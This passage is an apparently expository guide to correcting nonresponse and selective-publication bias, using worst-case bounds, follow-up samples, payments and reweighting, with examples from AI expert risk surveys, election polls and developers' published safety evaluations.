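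Employees who did not sign the letter do not necessarily oppose it. Some may not have seen it, and others may have agreed with it but worried about their careers or disliked a phrase. About 190 people signed after akrolsmir's copy was made, and an analyst who counted non-signers as opponents on 28 July would have misclassified them. The minimum also applies only to what the letter requests, which is preparation to slow development, not an immediate slowdown. It assumes that the people who signed meant it and that the anonymous signers work where they say they do.

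### Narrowing the limits with an assumption

The worst cases are often implausible. An analyst who can defend a claim about the missing answers can replace *L* and *H* with tighter values and keep the rest of the formula.

The mildest useful assumption, called a monotonicity assumption, specifies only the direction of the difference between withheld and published results. For evaluations, it might be that withheld results are on average no better than published ones. The failure rate among published results then becomes the lower limit. For the developer with 100 evaluations, this raises the lower limit from 8% to 11% and leaves the upper limit at 36%. The assumption is plausible when a developer has seen all its results, chooses freely which to publish and benefits from looking safe. It could fail if the developer thought some easy tests its model passed were too dull to mention, or published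 an alarming result to show how capable the model was.

The direction of nonresponse bias in surveys is often disputed. The mean for all recipients of Bensinger's survey falls between 0.15 and 0.40 if nonrespondents were on average no more worried than respondents, and between 0.40 and 0.77 if they were no less worried. Those who suspect that worried people are keener to answer would choose the lower range. AI Impacts agrees that safety researchers were probably more likely to take the ESPAI, but it also found that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to take part and gave higher median risks, so assuming a single direction of bias for the whole group is hard to defend.

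An assumption about whether nonrespondents would have given higher or lower answers than respondents can also limit a median when the response rate is below 50%, but it has to be stronger than an assumption about averages. The median for everyone contacted in the 2023 ESPAI is at most 5% if, for every probability, the share of nonrespondents who would have answered above it is no larger than the share of respondents who did.

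An analyst might instead assume that the researchers who did not answer the ESPAI question would have had a mean between 5% and 30%. The mean for everyone contacted is then between about 7% and 28%. This is barely narrower than the assumed range because six in seven answers are missing, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption.

### The total margin of error

The margin of error that pollsters publish usually covers only sampling error. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a figure that includes nonresponse as well. They begin with the midpoint of the worst-case bounds,

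*rm* + ½(1 − *r*),

because no other estimate has a smaller error in the worst case when the sample is very large. The total margin of error is the largest typical error (the root of the mean squared error) that this estimate could have:

½ √( *r*² / *N* + (1 − *r*)² )

*N* is the number of respondents. The first term under the root comes from sampling and the second from nonresponse.

Dominitz and Manski use a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 as their example. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded, a response rate of 1.4%. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% supported Donald Trump. The sampling term under the root is about 0.0000001 and the nonresponse term is 0.97, so nearly all of the total margin comes from nonresponse. Dominitz and Manski then recalculate the result under stronger assumptions.

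| Assumption about nonrespondents | Estimate for Trump | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Same views as respondents | 54.4% | ±2.5 points, sampling only |
| None | 50.1% | ±49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% support him | 50.1% | ±19.7 points |
| His support is 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents | 49.5% | ±5.1 points |

The last assumption reflects a suspicion that supporters of the trailing candidate, then Joe Biden, were less willing to answer. Although mild, this assumption removes Trump's lead from the estimate. The margins are not quite comparable, because the conventional margin is multiplied by 1.96 to give a 95% interval and the total margins are not. Treating them the same way would make the difference larger.

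The total margin of error is more useful for AI surveys than the midpoint. In a two-candidate race, 50% is at least a sensible starting point, but on a question about extinction it is just the middle of the scale. The midpoint for the 2023 ESPAI mean would be about 45%, nearly three times the respondents' mean, so reporting it as what researchers think would be odd. Reporting the limits themselves, or the respondents' mean with the total margin, would mislead fewer readers.

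### Whether wide limits are useless

Worst-case bounds make poor final estimates, and many researchers consider them too conservative to be worth calculating. The ESPAI's upper limit of 88%, for example, assumes that all of the roughly 15,700 researchers who ignored the survey are certain that AI will cause a catastrophe, which nobody believes.

Horowitz and Manski defend these limits as a "domain of consensus", a range that people can accept even when they disagree about which assumptions to make. Someone who thinks worried experts answer more often and someone who thinks they answer less often can both agree that Bensinger's mean lies between 0.15 and 0.77. They disagree about where in that range it falls because they disagree about the nonrespondents, and more arithmetic on the 44 replies will not settle that.

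Even wide limits can also settle some weak claims. AI Impacts says people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. In the 2023 survey, about 620 researchers answering just one version of the question gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. Their answers disprove the assumption whatever the nonrespondents think, but they cannot show that such views are typical.

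The limits also help check estimates that do make assumptions about the missing answers. In the employment survey, Horowitz and Manski applied the weights supplied with the data and got an employment rate of 79.6%. This is within the limits, but it can be true only if 86.7% of the nonrespondents had jobs, compared with 78% of the respondents. Other research had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to be employed, so using the weights meant assuming the opposite of what the evidence suggested.

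Better data can narrow the limits without any assumption about the people who still don't respond. For a proportion, each additional percentage point of response narrows the gap between the limits by one percentage point. Coppock et al. (2017) combine worst-case bounds with a follow-up of some nonrespondents, which can produce informative limits from fairly weak assumptions.

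## Using late responses, reminders and follow-up samples

Worst-case bounds are wide because they use nothing about the missing answers except their number. The people running a survey usually know more. They can see who replied at once and who needed several reminders, and they can try harder to get answers from some of the people who never replied.

### Extrapolating from late replies

Survey researchers use the term "continuum of resistance" for the idea that people who answer late resemble people who never answer. Under this idea, everyone invited can be ranked by how much persuasion they need to respond. The most willing people answer the invitation, some less willing people answer after each reminder, and the least willing never answer. If opinions shift steadily along this ranking, the difference between early and late replies shows in which direction the missing answers differ from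 those received.

An analyst sorts the replies into waves, one for the invitation and one for each reminder, then compares the waves and extends the trend to the people who never replied. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues sent most invitations on 15 October and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, so those replies would form five waves. A tenth of the addresses belonged to a pilot that began on 11 October and had its own reminder dates, so two people who replied on the same day may have needed different numbers of reminders. The analyst should therefore sort replies by the number of messages each person had received before replying, rather than by date.

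Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey asking whether AI carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Of the 150 who reply, 60 (40%) say yes. Among the 75 who reply before a reminder is sent, 33 (44%) say yes, compared with 27 (36%) of the 75 who reply after it. The estimate for the 850 people who never reply depends heavily on the rule the analyst uses to extrapolate from that eight-point drop.

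| Assumption about the 850 nonrespondents | Their share saying yes | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as all respondents | 40% | 40% |
| Same as late respondents | 36% | 37% |
| Eight points below late respondents | 28% | 30% |
| Normal-curve model | 21% | 24% |
| Straight line through the two waves | −13% | impossible |

The straight line gives a negative share because the two waves cover only the first 15% of the ranking. Their midpoints are at 3.75% and 11.25%, and the line drops eight points over that distance. To reach the nonrespondents' midpoint, at 57.5%, it has to extend about six times that distance past the second wave. With an 80% response rate and two equal waves, it would have to extend only three-quarters of the distance between the waves' midpoints.

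The normal-curve model comes from Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup*. It gives each person two hidden scores, *ε* for their inclination to say yes and *u* for their willingness to reply. Without any background information about the people invited, a person

says yes if *β* + *ε* ≥ 0

and has replied by message *t* if *α*ₜ + *u* ≥ 0.

Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation *ρ*. A positive *ρ* means that people who are more inclined to reply are also more inclined to say yes. In the example, 7.5% of people had replied before the reminder and 15% by the end, so *α*₁ is −1.44 and *α*₂ is −1.04. The share saying yes was 44% among the early replies and 40% among all replies, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.30 and a *β* of about −0.71. The share of the whole group that would say yes is the area under the normal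 curve to the left of *β*, or 24%.

This estimate depends heavily on a few replies. If three more early respondents and three fewer late ones had said yes, the overall share would still be 40%, but the model's estimate would fall to about 15%. The opposite changes would make the waves identical and raise the estimate to 40%. Chance could easily produce differences of that size in waves of 75 people.

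Larger waves would solve that problem, but researchers would still have to choose a curve. For surveys with more than one reminder, Harris and colleagues suggest partly checking the model by fitting it to the first two waves and seeing whether the same correlation explains the later ones. A poor fit would cast doubt on the model, but even a good fit would show only that the model describes people who eventually replied.

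### Tests against known answers

The usual reference for the method is Armstrong and Overton's *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys* (1977), which tested it on published mail surveys. They found that extrapolation generally predicted the direction of the bias correctly and estimated its size better than making no correction. Many later papers cite them for a weaker procedure, in which researchers compare early and late respondents, find no significant difference and conclude that nonresponse did not bias the results.

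Heffetz and Reeves (2019), in *Difficulty of Reaching Respondents and Nonresponse Bias*, counted how many calls or visits interviewers needed for each respondent in large American government surveys. Basic results, such as the unemployment rate, differed between people who were easy to reach and people who were hard to reach. The comparison includes only people who were eventually reached, so it cannot show whether the trend continues among those who never were.

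A direct test requires data on people who never answered. Harris and colleagues obtained such data by matching a survey of undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, repeated between 2015 and 2022, to the university's records. The table gives some of their figures for men. The "predicted" column assumes that nonrespondents differ from late respondents by as much as late respondents differ from early ones. The shares of first-year students are 100% minus the shares of the other years.

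| Male students | Early | Late | Predicted for nonrespondents | Actual nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From within the state | 61.7% | 57.6% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Racial minority | 24.2% | 28.7% | 33.2% | 30.2% |
| Third year | 17.6% | 18.4% | 19.2% | 23.6% |
| Fourth year | 16.8% | 15.4% | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| First year | 37.7% | 37.8% | 37.9% | 24.3% |

The method works well for home state and acceptably for race, but it gets the direction of the difference wrong for fourth-year students. It fails worst for first-year students, who make up 38% of both early and late respondents but only 24% of nonrespondents. Comparing the two waves would therefore miss the largest difference in the table.

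The records cover 12 characteristics, or 24 comparisons with men and women counted separately. Late respondents differed from early ones in the same direction as nonrespondents did in 16 comparisons and in the opposite direction in six. Early and late respondents did not differ in the other two. This is better than guessing, but an analyst with a single opinion question cannot tell whether its late responses point in the same direction as the missing ones or the opposite direction.

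Harris and colleagues' real question was how many students intended to become entrepreneurs, which no university record contains. Among men, 37.4% of early respondents and 36.3% of late ones said they did. Among women the share rose slightly, from 16.7% to 17.9%. The model used these small differences to estimate a gender gap of 19 percentage points for all students, compared with 21 among respondents. Harris and colleagues call their evidence of bias suggestive, which seems right given the results for the student records.

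### When lateness has another cause

Answers may change in the time between survey waves, but researchers using wave analysis attribute every difference between early and late replies to willingness to respond. Harris and colleagues give the example of a survey during a pandemic that asks whether people are currently ill. Late replies would differ from early ones because the disease had spread or receded. Asking whether people were ill on a fixed date would remove most of the problem.

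Forecasts about AI are unusually exposed to news that arrives while a survey is open. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In one question, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The question used results published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. When the round opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

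Someone who replied in April could reasonably have predicted 2.5 hours. Someone who replied in the last four days and had read the news would have known that this was already too low. If late replies were higher, an analyst comparing waves would take the rise as a sign that reluctant panelists expect faster progress, and would raise the estimate for the people who never replied. The analyst can avoid this by using only replies from before 8 May, or by comparing waves on questions that the news did not affect. The analyst also has to decide whether to estimate what the panel thought before the result or after it.

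A panel gives better evidence about nonrespondents than late responses do, because many people who skip one round have answered another. In this panel, 264 experts and forecasters completed both the first round, in mid-2025, and the later one in April and May. Both rounds asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, and the experts' average rose by 0.20. If an expert answered in 2025 and then dropped out, the analyst can estimate the missing answer by adding 0.20 to the earlier one. This assumes that dropouts changed their views as much as the other experts did, which is a weaker assumption than that the two groups hold the same views.

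Some surveys lack the information needed for wave analysis. In the spreadsheet that accompanies *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger randomised the order of the replies, a sensible precaution in a small field where colleagues might guess who had answered when. He reports response rates of about 30%, 29% and 28% for people who received the survey on 3–4 May, around 10 May and on 15–17 May, respectively. These rates suggest that having less time to answer did not deter people, but they don't show whether people who replied quickly gave lower probabilities than those who took longer.

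### Following up a random sample

Extrapolation is unnecessary if the organisers can get answers from some of the nonrespondents and choose those people at random. Hansen and Hurwitz worked out the method in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946) for surveys that began with cheap postal questionnaires and continued with expensive interviews. The organisers draw a random subsample of the nonrespondents, obtain an answer from every one of them, and use the subsample's mean, *f*, for the unknown term in the formula behind the worst-case bounds. With *r* as the response rate and *m* as the respondents' mean, as before,

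estimate = *rm* + (1 − *r*)*f*

Because the draw is random, *f* would equal the nonrespondents' true mean on average over repeated draws. The estimate is therefore unbiased regardless of why people ignored the survey.

In the survey of 1,000 researchers, 15% replied and 40% of those said yes. The organisers now choose 200 of the 850 nonrespondents at random and persuade all of them to answer. Fifty, or 25%, say yes. The estimate for the whole group is

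0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.27

Pooling all 350 answers without weighting would give 31%, but this would give the original respondents too much weight. Each person in the follow-up represents 4.25 nonrespondents, so their answer should count 4.25 times as much as an original respondent's.

When the survey went to everyone in the target group, the only sampling error comes from the follow-up. With *n* people followed up out of *M* nonrespondents, the standard error for a proportion is approximately

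(1 − *r*) √( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*M*) )

which is 0.023 here. The 95% interval runs from about 23% to 32%. Without the follow-up, the worst-case bounds on the same survey are 6% and 91%, so 200 well-chosen answers have done far more than the 150 that arrived by themselves.

The guarantee depends on everyone in the subsample answering. Suppose only 100 of the 200 reply and 25 of them say yes. The analyst could treat the 100 as a complete subsample and report 27% again, but that assumes the other 100 are similar, which is the kind of assumption the follow-up was supposed to remove. The analyst could instead assume nothing about the missing answers and apply worst-case bounds. Between 25 and 125 of the 200 would then say yes, which puts the share among initial nonrespondents between 12.5% and 62.5% and the share in the whole group between 17% and 59%, before allowing for sampling error.

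Even so, the incomplete follow-up has halved the distance between the bounds. If *q* is the share of the subsample that answers, the distance is (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), or 42.5 points here. The organisers could get equally narrow bounds by sending more reminders to everybody, but they would have to raise the overall response rate from 15% to 57.5%, which means persuading 425 more people to answer instead of 100. Following up a random subsample takes less work because each person in it represents others whom nobody has to contact. The same estimator applies to safety evaluations if an outsider can inspect a random sample of the unpublished ones.

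Müller and Bostrom followed up with nonrespondents to their 2012–2013 survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, because they worried that people who thought the idea of human-level AI unlikely or confused would ignore the questionnaire. They chose 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited researchers both gave earlier dates, averaging about 2025 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, compared with a median of 2050 among their peers who had answered the first time. The third respondent, from the philosophy conference, gave a date earlier than that group's mean but later than its median.

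Müller and Bostrom conclude that they found no support for the worry, but add that the sample is too small for confident judgment. The second point deserves more weight. A follow-up with an 11% response rate is about as selective as the survey it is meant to check, and in these two groups it would narrow the worst-case bounds on a proportion only from about 62 percentage points to about 55. The people who answered after a personal email were also presumably less determined to refuse than those who still didn't answer. Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference and called the questionnaire biased, was unlikely to respond to a reminder.

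### Randomised payments

Organisers can also vary the encouragement at random from the start, for example by offering $50 to one randomly chosen group and nothing to the other. The two groups then hold the same range of opinions before anyone replies. The payment will normally raise the response rate, but if willingness to answer is unrelated to opinion, the groups' average answers should still match. A difference larger than expected by chance is evidence of selection, and the organisers can detect it without knowing anything about the people who didn't reply.

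The comparison also gives an estimate for the people whom the payment brought in. Let the response rates be *r*₀ without payment and *r*₁ with it, and the average answers *m*₀ and *m*₁. Then

average among the extra respondents = (*r*₁*m*₁ − *r*₀*m*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Suppose 10% of people reply without payment and 45% of them say yes, while 20% reply with payment and 40% of them say yes. The extra respondents must then have said yes at a rate of (0.080 − 0.045) / 0.10, or 35%. This calculation assumes that payment deters nobody and does not change anyone's answer. The first assumption can fail because some people who would answer for free out of a wish to help may lose that wish when offered payment.

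*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes a national version of this experiment. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to a survey about the labour market during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and randomly assigned them different payments. It then linked the survey to official records for the whole population, including people who did not take part, so the researchers could compare every estimate with the true population figure.

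Higher payments brought in more people but made the bias worse, because the people attracted by the larger payments differed more from nonparticipants than those who took part for less. Survey answers also differed between the payment groups, even after adjusting for observed characteristics, so the test worked as intended. Methods that try to correct for hidden differences did less well. Some, including worst-case bounds, gave ranges that contained the true figure but were very wide, while others gave narrow answers that were wrong.

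Dutz and colleagues attribute these failures to two kinds of nonparticipant. Some had seen the invitation and decided the payment was too small, while others had never noticed it and might have taken part if they had. These two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. Payments mostly influence people who have seen the invitation, and reminder emails mostly reach people who missed it, so the two methods changed the mix of participants in opposite ways.

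This is a serious objection to the continuum of resistance, which puts everyone on a single scale. Imagine that of the 850 researchers who ignored the invented survey, 400 never saw the email and 450 saw it but thought the subject silly. In the first group 45% would say yes, and in the second 10% would. A reminder would mainly bring in people from the first group. Late respondents would therefore say yes at a higher rate than the original 40%, and a wave analysis would raise the estimate, although the true share among all 850 is 26%. About 97% of the people who ignored the 2023 ESPAI never looked at the questions, and nobody knows how many of them had read the email and decided not to click.

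The Norwegian result also led the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research network that publishes guidance on field experiments, to revise its advice. It had told researchers that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving that subsample extra weight would reduce bias. This is correct when everyone in the subsample responds, but a partly answered follow-up can make the estimate worse if the extra effort attracts unrepresentative people.

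The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) included a small experiment of this kind. The team put its addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered the next 1,003 nothing. After four days the response rate was "substantially higher" in the group offered payment, in the words of Grace and colleagues, and the team extended the offer to everyone. AI Impacts' page on the survey gives neither response rate and does not compare the two groups' answers. The pilot is good evidence that payment raised participation, but the published account does not show whether it also changed the mix of opinions, which matters more for bias.

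An analyst with the pilot data could compare the two groups' answers from before 15 October, while their offers still differed, but the test would be weak. If 10% of the unpaid group and 20% of the paid group had replied by then, about 50 unpaid and 100 paid respondents would have seen the most widely assigned extinction question. Chance alone could then produce a gap of up to 17 percentage points in the share who put the risk at 10% or more.

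Larger payments to fewer people might have been a better use of the money. A commenter on AI Impacts' online summary of the results suggested offering $100 each to about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers. Someone who appeared to be from the survey team replied that a $100 offer the year before had "if anything" lowered the response rate, but gave no figures. The commenter doubted that the drop was more than chance. Paying all 2,778 respondents $50 each would cost about $139,000. The same sum would pay $500 each to 278 randomly chosen nonrespondents, and if nearly all of them answered, the survey could estimate the share of worried researchers to within about five points. It is unknown whether $500 would persuade nearly all of them, and the reported result of the $100 offer is a reason for doubt.

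### Results that come out late

Whole studies can be late as well as individual replies. An analyst who counts the safety tests that a developer ran in the last few months will find fewer than the developer will eventually publish, and may mistake the shortfall for a decline in testing. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that doctors report weeks after the diagnosis. Their simplest correction divides the count so far by the share expected to have appeared by now:

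estimated total = number published so far / *F*(*d*)

*F*(*d*) is the share of past results that came out within time *d*. Suppose a developer has usually published 40% of its results within three months of the end of the quarter in which it ran the tests, 70% within six months and 90% within nine. At the end of December, the analyst counts the published results.

| Tests run in | Months since | Published so far | Share expected by now | Estimated total |
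|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 9 | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| April–June | 6 | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| July–September | 3 | 8 | 40% | 20 |

The raw counts fall by more than half over the year, but the corrected counts are level. The most recent estimate is the least certain. If the developer ran 20 publishable tests in the summer, and each had a 40% chance of being published by December, the published count could easily be anywhere from 4 to 12, which would give an estimate anywhere from 10 to 30.

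The analyst should calculate *F* only from periods old enough that nearly all the results the developer will eventually publish are already out. For recent tests, only short delays have been recorded, so including those tests makes the developer look faster to publish than it is. The estimated total also leaves out any test the developer withholds permanently, because that test appears neither in the count nor in the data used to calculate *F*.

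Bad results may take longer to appear than good ones, in which case each kind needs its own *F*. Suppose that after three months, half of all passes are usually public but only a fifth of failures. If 10 passes and 2 failures are public, the visible failure rate is 17%. Dividing each count by its own *F* gives 20 passes and 10 failures, a rate of 33%. Using the same *F* for both would have left the rate at 17%.

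This method assumes that delays stay the same. If a new rule makes the developer publish everything within three months, all 20 summer tests will be public by December, and dividing by the old 40% will give an estimate of 50. If the developer's lawyers instead start reviewing each result and add three months to the process, none will be public by then and the estimate will be zero. Neither error is visible from the calculation, so the analyst has to watch for policy changes and start a new record of delays after each one.

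The delay in publishing ESPAI results grew from under three months in one round to about 21 months in the next. Someone who relied on the earlier delay would have expected the 2024 results by March 2025, and by that summer might have concluded that no 2024 survey had taken place.

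## Reweighting the answers that were published

Outside analysts rarely have the access needed to follow up with nonrespondents, but they may know something about the whole group, such as how many of the invited researchers are women or how many of a developer's tests concern biology. If one category is underrepresented among the published answers, the analyst can count each answer from it more heavily. This removes the bias if the data are missing at random given the characteristics used.

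### Post-stratification

Post-stratification sorts the respondents into categories whose sizes in the whole group are known. Write *W*ⱼ for category *j*'s share of the whole group and *m*ⱼ for the mean answer of its respondents. Then

estimate = Σ *W*ⱼ*m*ⱼ

Giving every respondent in category *j* a weight of *W*ⱼ/*w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the category's share of the respondents, produces the same result.

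In the 2023 ESPAI, women were around a tenth of the researchers invited and, according to AI Impacts, took part at about 66% of the base rate. They were therefore about 6.6% of respondents. Each woman's answer gets a weight of 0.10/0.066, or 1.52, and each man's a weight of 0.90/0.934, or 0.96. If women's mean answer differs from men's by 10 percentage points, reweighting moves the overall mean by

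(0.10 − 0.066) × 10 = 0.34 points.

The correction is small because women are a small part of the group, even though a 10-point gap would be large next to an overall mean of 16.2%.

The 66% is itself an estimate. Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and used public data to guess each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year and type of employer. If about a tenth of these people were women, the estimate depends on roughly 25 women among the respondents and 60 among the nonrespondents. Sampling error alone would then give a 95% interval from about 40% to 100%. Even at 40%, the correction would be only about half a point.

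### What the ESPAI's own checks found

The appendices to the ESPAI paper compare several groups' response rates and, separately, their opinions. A group can bias the result only if it differs from the others in both.

| Group | Response | Difference in answers | Approximate effect of reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% of base rate | Less extreme outcomes, good or bad | 0.34 points for each 10-point gap |
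| Asia | 84% of base rate | Human-level AI 11 years earlier, higher median risk | Date moves 0.8 years earlier |
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Same median extinction risk, 5% | None on that median |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% of base rate | 59.0% give "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% overall | At most 0.3 points if they are half the group |

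The effects in the last column are calculated from the published figures, because Grace and colleagues describe no reweighting of their results. Of the 1,609 people who answered the question on human-level AI and whose region of undergraduate study is known, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. Dividing by 0.84 gives a population share of 46%. Multiplying this seven-point increase by the 11-year gap moves the forecast about 0.8 years earlier, from 2047 to 2046.

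This assumes that the 84% applies to people who studied in Asia. AI Impacts describes it that way, but the paper gives it for "people in Asia", which could refer to where researchers live now. Many researchers who studied in Asia work elsewhere, and their response rate may differ.

Reweighting medians takes more care, because the median of a combined group is not the average of its parts' medians. The median extinction risk was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. On the most widely assigned extinction question, 47% of all respondents gave at least 10%. Raising the share who had studied in Asia from 39% to 46% would bring that figure to 50%, and the median to 10%, only if that group were about 40 percentage points more likely than everyone else to give such an answer. The reweighted median is therefore probably still below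 10%.

Critics of the survey mostly worry about a different characteristic, interest in AI risk. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. No public record shows how much the nonrespondents had thought about it, so the population share needed for reweighting is unknown. The appendix is also unclear about the size of the difference in opinion. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes over a 10% chance, while in another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. Both cannot be right if the tables define the group the same way.

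### Raking

Post-stratifying on gender and region together requires the population share of every combination, such as women who studied in Asia. Raking requires only the separate totals for each characteristic. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the gender totals, then the region totals, and repeats until the weights match both.

Suppose 200 people respond, and the analyst knows that a representative 200 would include 20 women and 92 people who had studied in Asia.

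| | Respondents | After adjusting for gender | After adjusting for region | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Asia | 4 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 1.71 |
| Women, elsewhere | 10 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 1.32 |
| Men, Asia | 76 | 73.5 | 85.4 | 1.12 |
| Men, elsewhere | 110 | 106.5 | 95.2 | 0.86 |

Adjusting for region reduces the weighted number of women from 20 to 19.4, so the analyst adjusts for gender again. After a second round, both totals are correct to within 0.01, but the counts for combinations of gender and region may still be wrong. If a representative sample of 200 would include 12 women who had studied in Asia, raking would still count about seven, because both totals can be correct even when that group is undercounted.

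### Weighting by the chance of answering

As the first section showed, each result enters the published set in proportion to its disclosure probability. Inverse-probability weighting reverses this by dividing by an estimate of that probability, *p̂*ᵢ:

estimate = Σ (*y*ᵢ/*p̂*ᵢ) / Σ (1/*p̂*ᵢ)

Both sums include only the published answers. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 10% of the women and 16% of the men responded, so each woman who answered represents about ten invited women and each man about six invited men. When the weights depend on only one characteristic, such as gender, this method gives the same estimate as post-stratification.

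The method is more useful with many characteristics, because a statistical model can estimate each person's probability of answering from all of them. The ESPAI team could fit such a model to its samples of respondents and nonrespondents, after correcting for the fact that respondents make up a much larger share of the samples than the true 15%. The main danger is that people with very small estimated probabilities get very large weights. Someone with an estimated 1% chance of answering gets a weight of 100, so a single odd reply can move the total. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

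Multilevel regression with post-stratification models the answers instead. It predicts the mean answer for every combination of characteristics, then averages the predictions using the population sizes *N*ⱼ:

estimate = Σ *N*ⱼ × prediction for *j* / Σ *N*ⱼ

For a combination with few respondents, such as the four women above who had studied in Asia, the model moves their average answer towards the answers of similar people. The fewer respondents there are, the further the average moves. The analyst can therefore use many more combinations than ordinary post-stratification could support.

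Doubly robust estimation uses both kinds of model. With *ŷ*ᵢ as the predicted answer of person *i* and *N* as the number of people in the whole group,

estimate = (1/*N*) × [ Σ *ŷ*ᵢ over everyone + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)/*p̂*ᵢ over respondents ]

The second sum corrects the first using the model's prediction errors for respondents. If the model predicts a mean of 20% and respondents' answers, after weighting, average 2 points above its predictions for them, the estimate is 22%. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model of answers or the model of who responds is right. If both are wrong, it can be worse than a simpler estimate.

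### The cost in precision, and empty categories

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few answers count for a lot. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as precise:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of answer *i*. In the raking example, the weights add up to 200 and their squares to about 206, so the effective sample size is 40,000/206, or 194. Correcting for gender and region therefore reduces precision about as much as losing six respondents would. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, so it can overstate the loss when opinions differ strongly between categories.

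Reweighting cannot correct for a group with no identified respondents. Bensinger's survey went to staff at DeepMind, but no respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, so the weight for DeepMind would be its share of recipients divided by zero. Some DeepMind staff may be among the 17 of 44 respondents who gave no affiliation, but those answers can't be weighted by employer either.

An analyst could merge DeepMind with OpenAI, which assumes that safety researchers at the two companies think alike, or drop DeepMind from the target group and say so. A multilevel model would produce a figure for DeepMind, but only from other organisations' answers. More cautiously, the analyst could apply worst-case bounds only to DeepMind's missing answers. If 10% of the recipients were at DeepMind, this would widen the range for any estimated mean probability by 10 percentage points.

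### Weighting evaluations

For evaluations, the natural categories are the developer, the risk area and the type of model, such as whether it is open-weight or has its safeguards switched on. Suppose two developers ran 200 evaluations and published 100. The analyst knows how many each developer ran in each of two risk areas.

| Developer and risk area | Run | Published | Published failures | Weight |
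|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, biology and chemistry | 40 | 10 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A, other | 60 | 50 | 5 | 1.2 |
| B, biology and chemistry | 30 | 5 | 1 | 6.0 |
| B, other | 70 | 35 | 7 | 2.0 |

The published failure rate is 17 out of 100. Multiplying each failure by its weight gives 42 failures in 200 evaluations, or 21%. The effective sample size is only 72, and one more failure among developer B's five biology and chemistry results would raise the estimate to 24%. Dividing the results by model type as well would double the number of categories and leave some nearly empty. Raking or a multilevel model would then be safer than post-stratification.

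The hardest column to fill in is the number of evaluations run, because outsiders rarely have a full list. Even the developer may not have one, since different teams test successive versions of a model during training. Publishing a complete list would also prompt questions about every missing score, reveal what the company is working on, and sometimes hint at a hazardous capability. An analyst can use a list reconstructed from public evidence, but tests that left no public trace will not affect the weights.

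Weighting the risk areas by a fixed mix doesn't require the list. In the example, developer A's published failure rate is 15% and developer B's is 20%, but if both risk areas count equally, A's rate rises to 25% and B's stays at 20%. A looked safer because five-sixths of its published results came from the area where it rarely failed. The reweighted comparison is often fairer than the raw one, but it estimates performance on a chosen mix of tests, not the failure rate over all the tests the developers ran.

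### Variables matter more than methods

Much of the evidence on how well weighting works comes from online opt-in surveys, whose respondents volunteer instead of being drawn at random. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) used over 30,000 interviews from three American panel companies and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys. They tried raking, propensity weighting (a form of inverse-probability weighting) and matching, which pairs each member of a model population with the most similar respondent and discards the rest. They applied each method first with demographic variables alone, then with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity added.

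| Average error, in percentage points | Demographics only | Political variables added |
|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 6.4 to 6.7 |
| Matching | 7.5 to 7.9 | 6.0 to 7.3 |

The ranges cover samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people. Without weights the average error was 8.4 points, so the best combination removed only about 30% of it. Adding the political variables reduced the error by a further 1.4 points on average, while no complex method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The right variables also depended on the question. The political ones cut the error on voting and other political engagement from 22.3 points to 10.6, but made the estimates for personal finance slightly worse.

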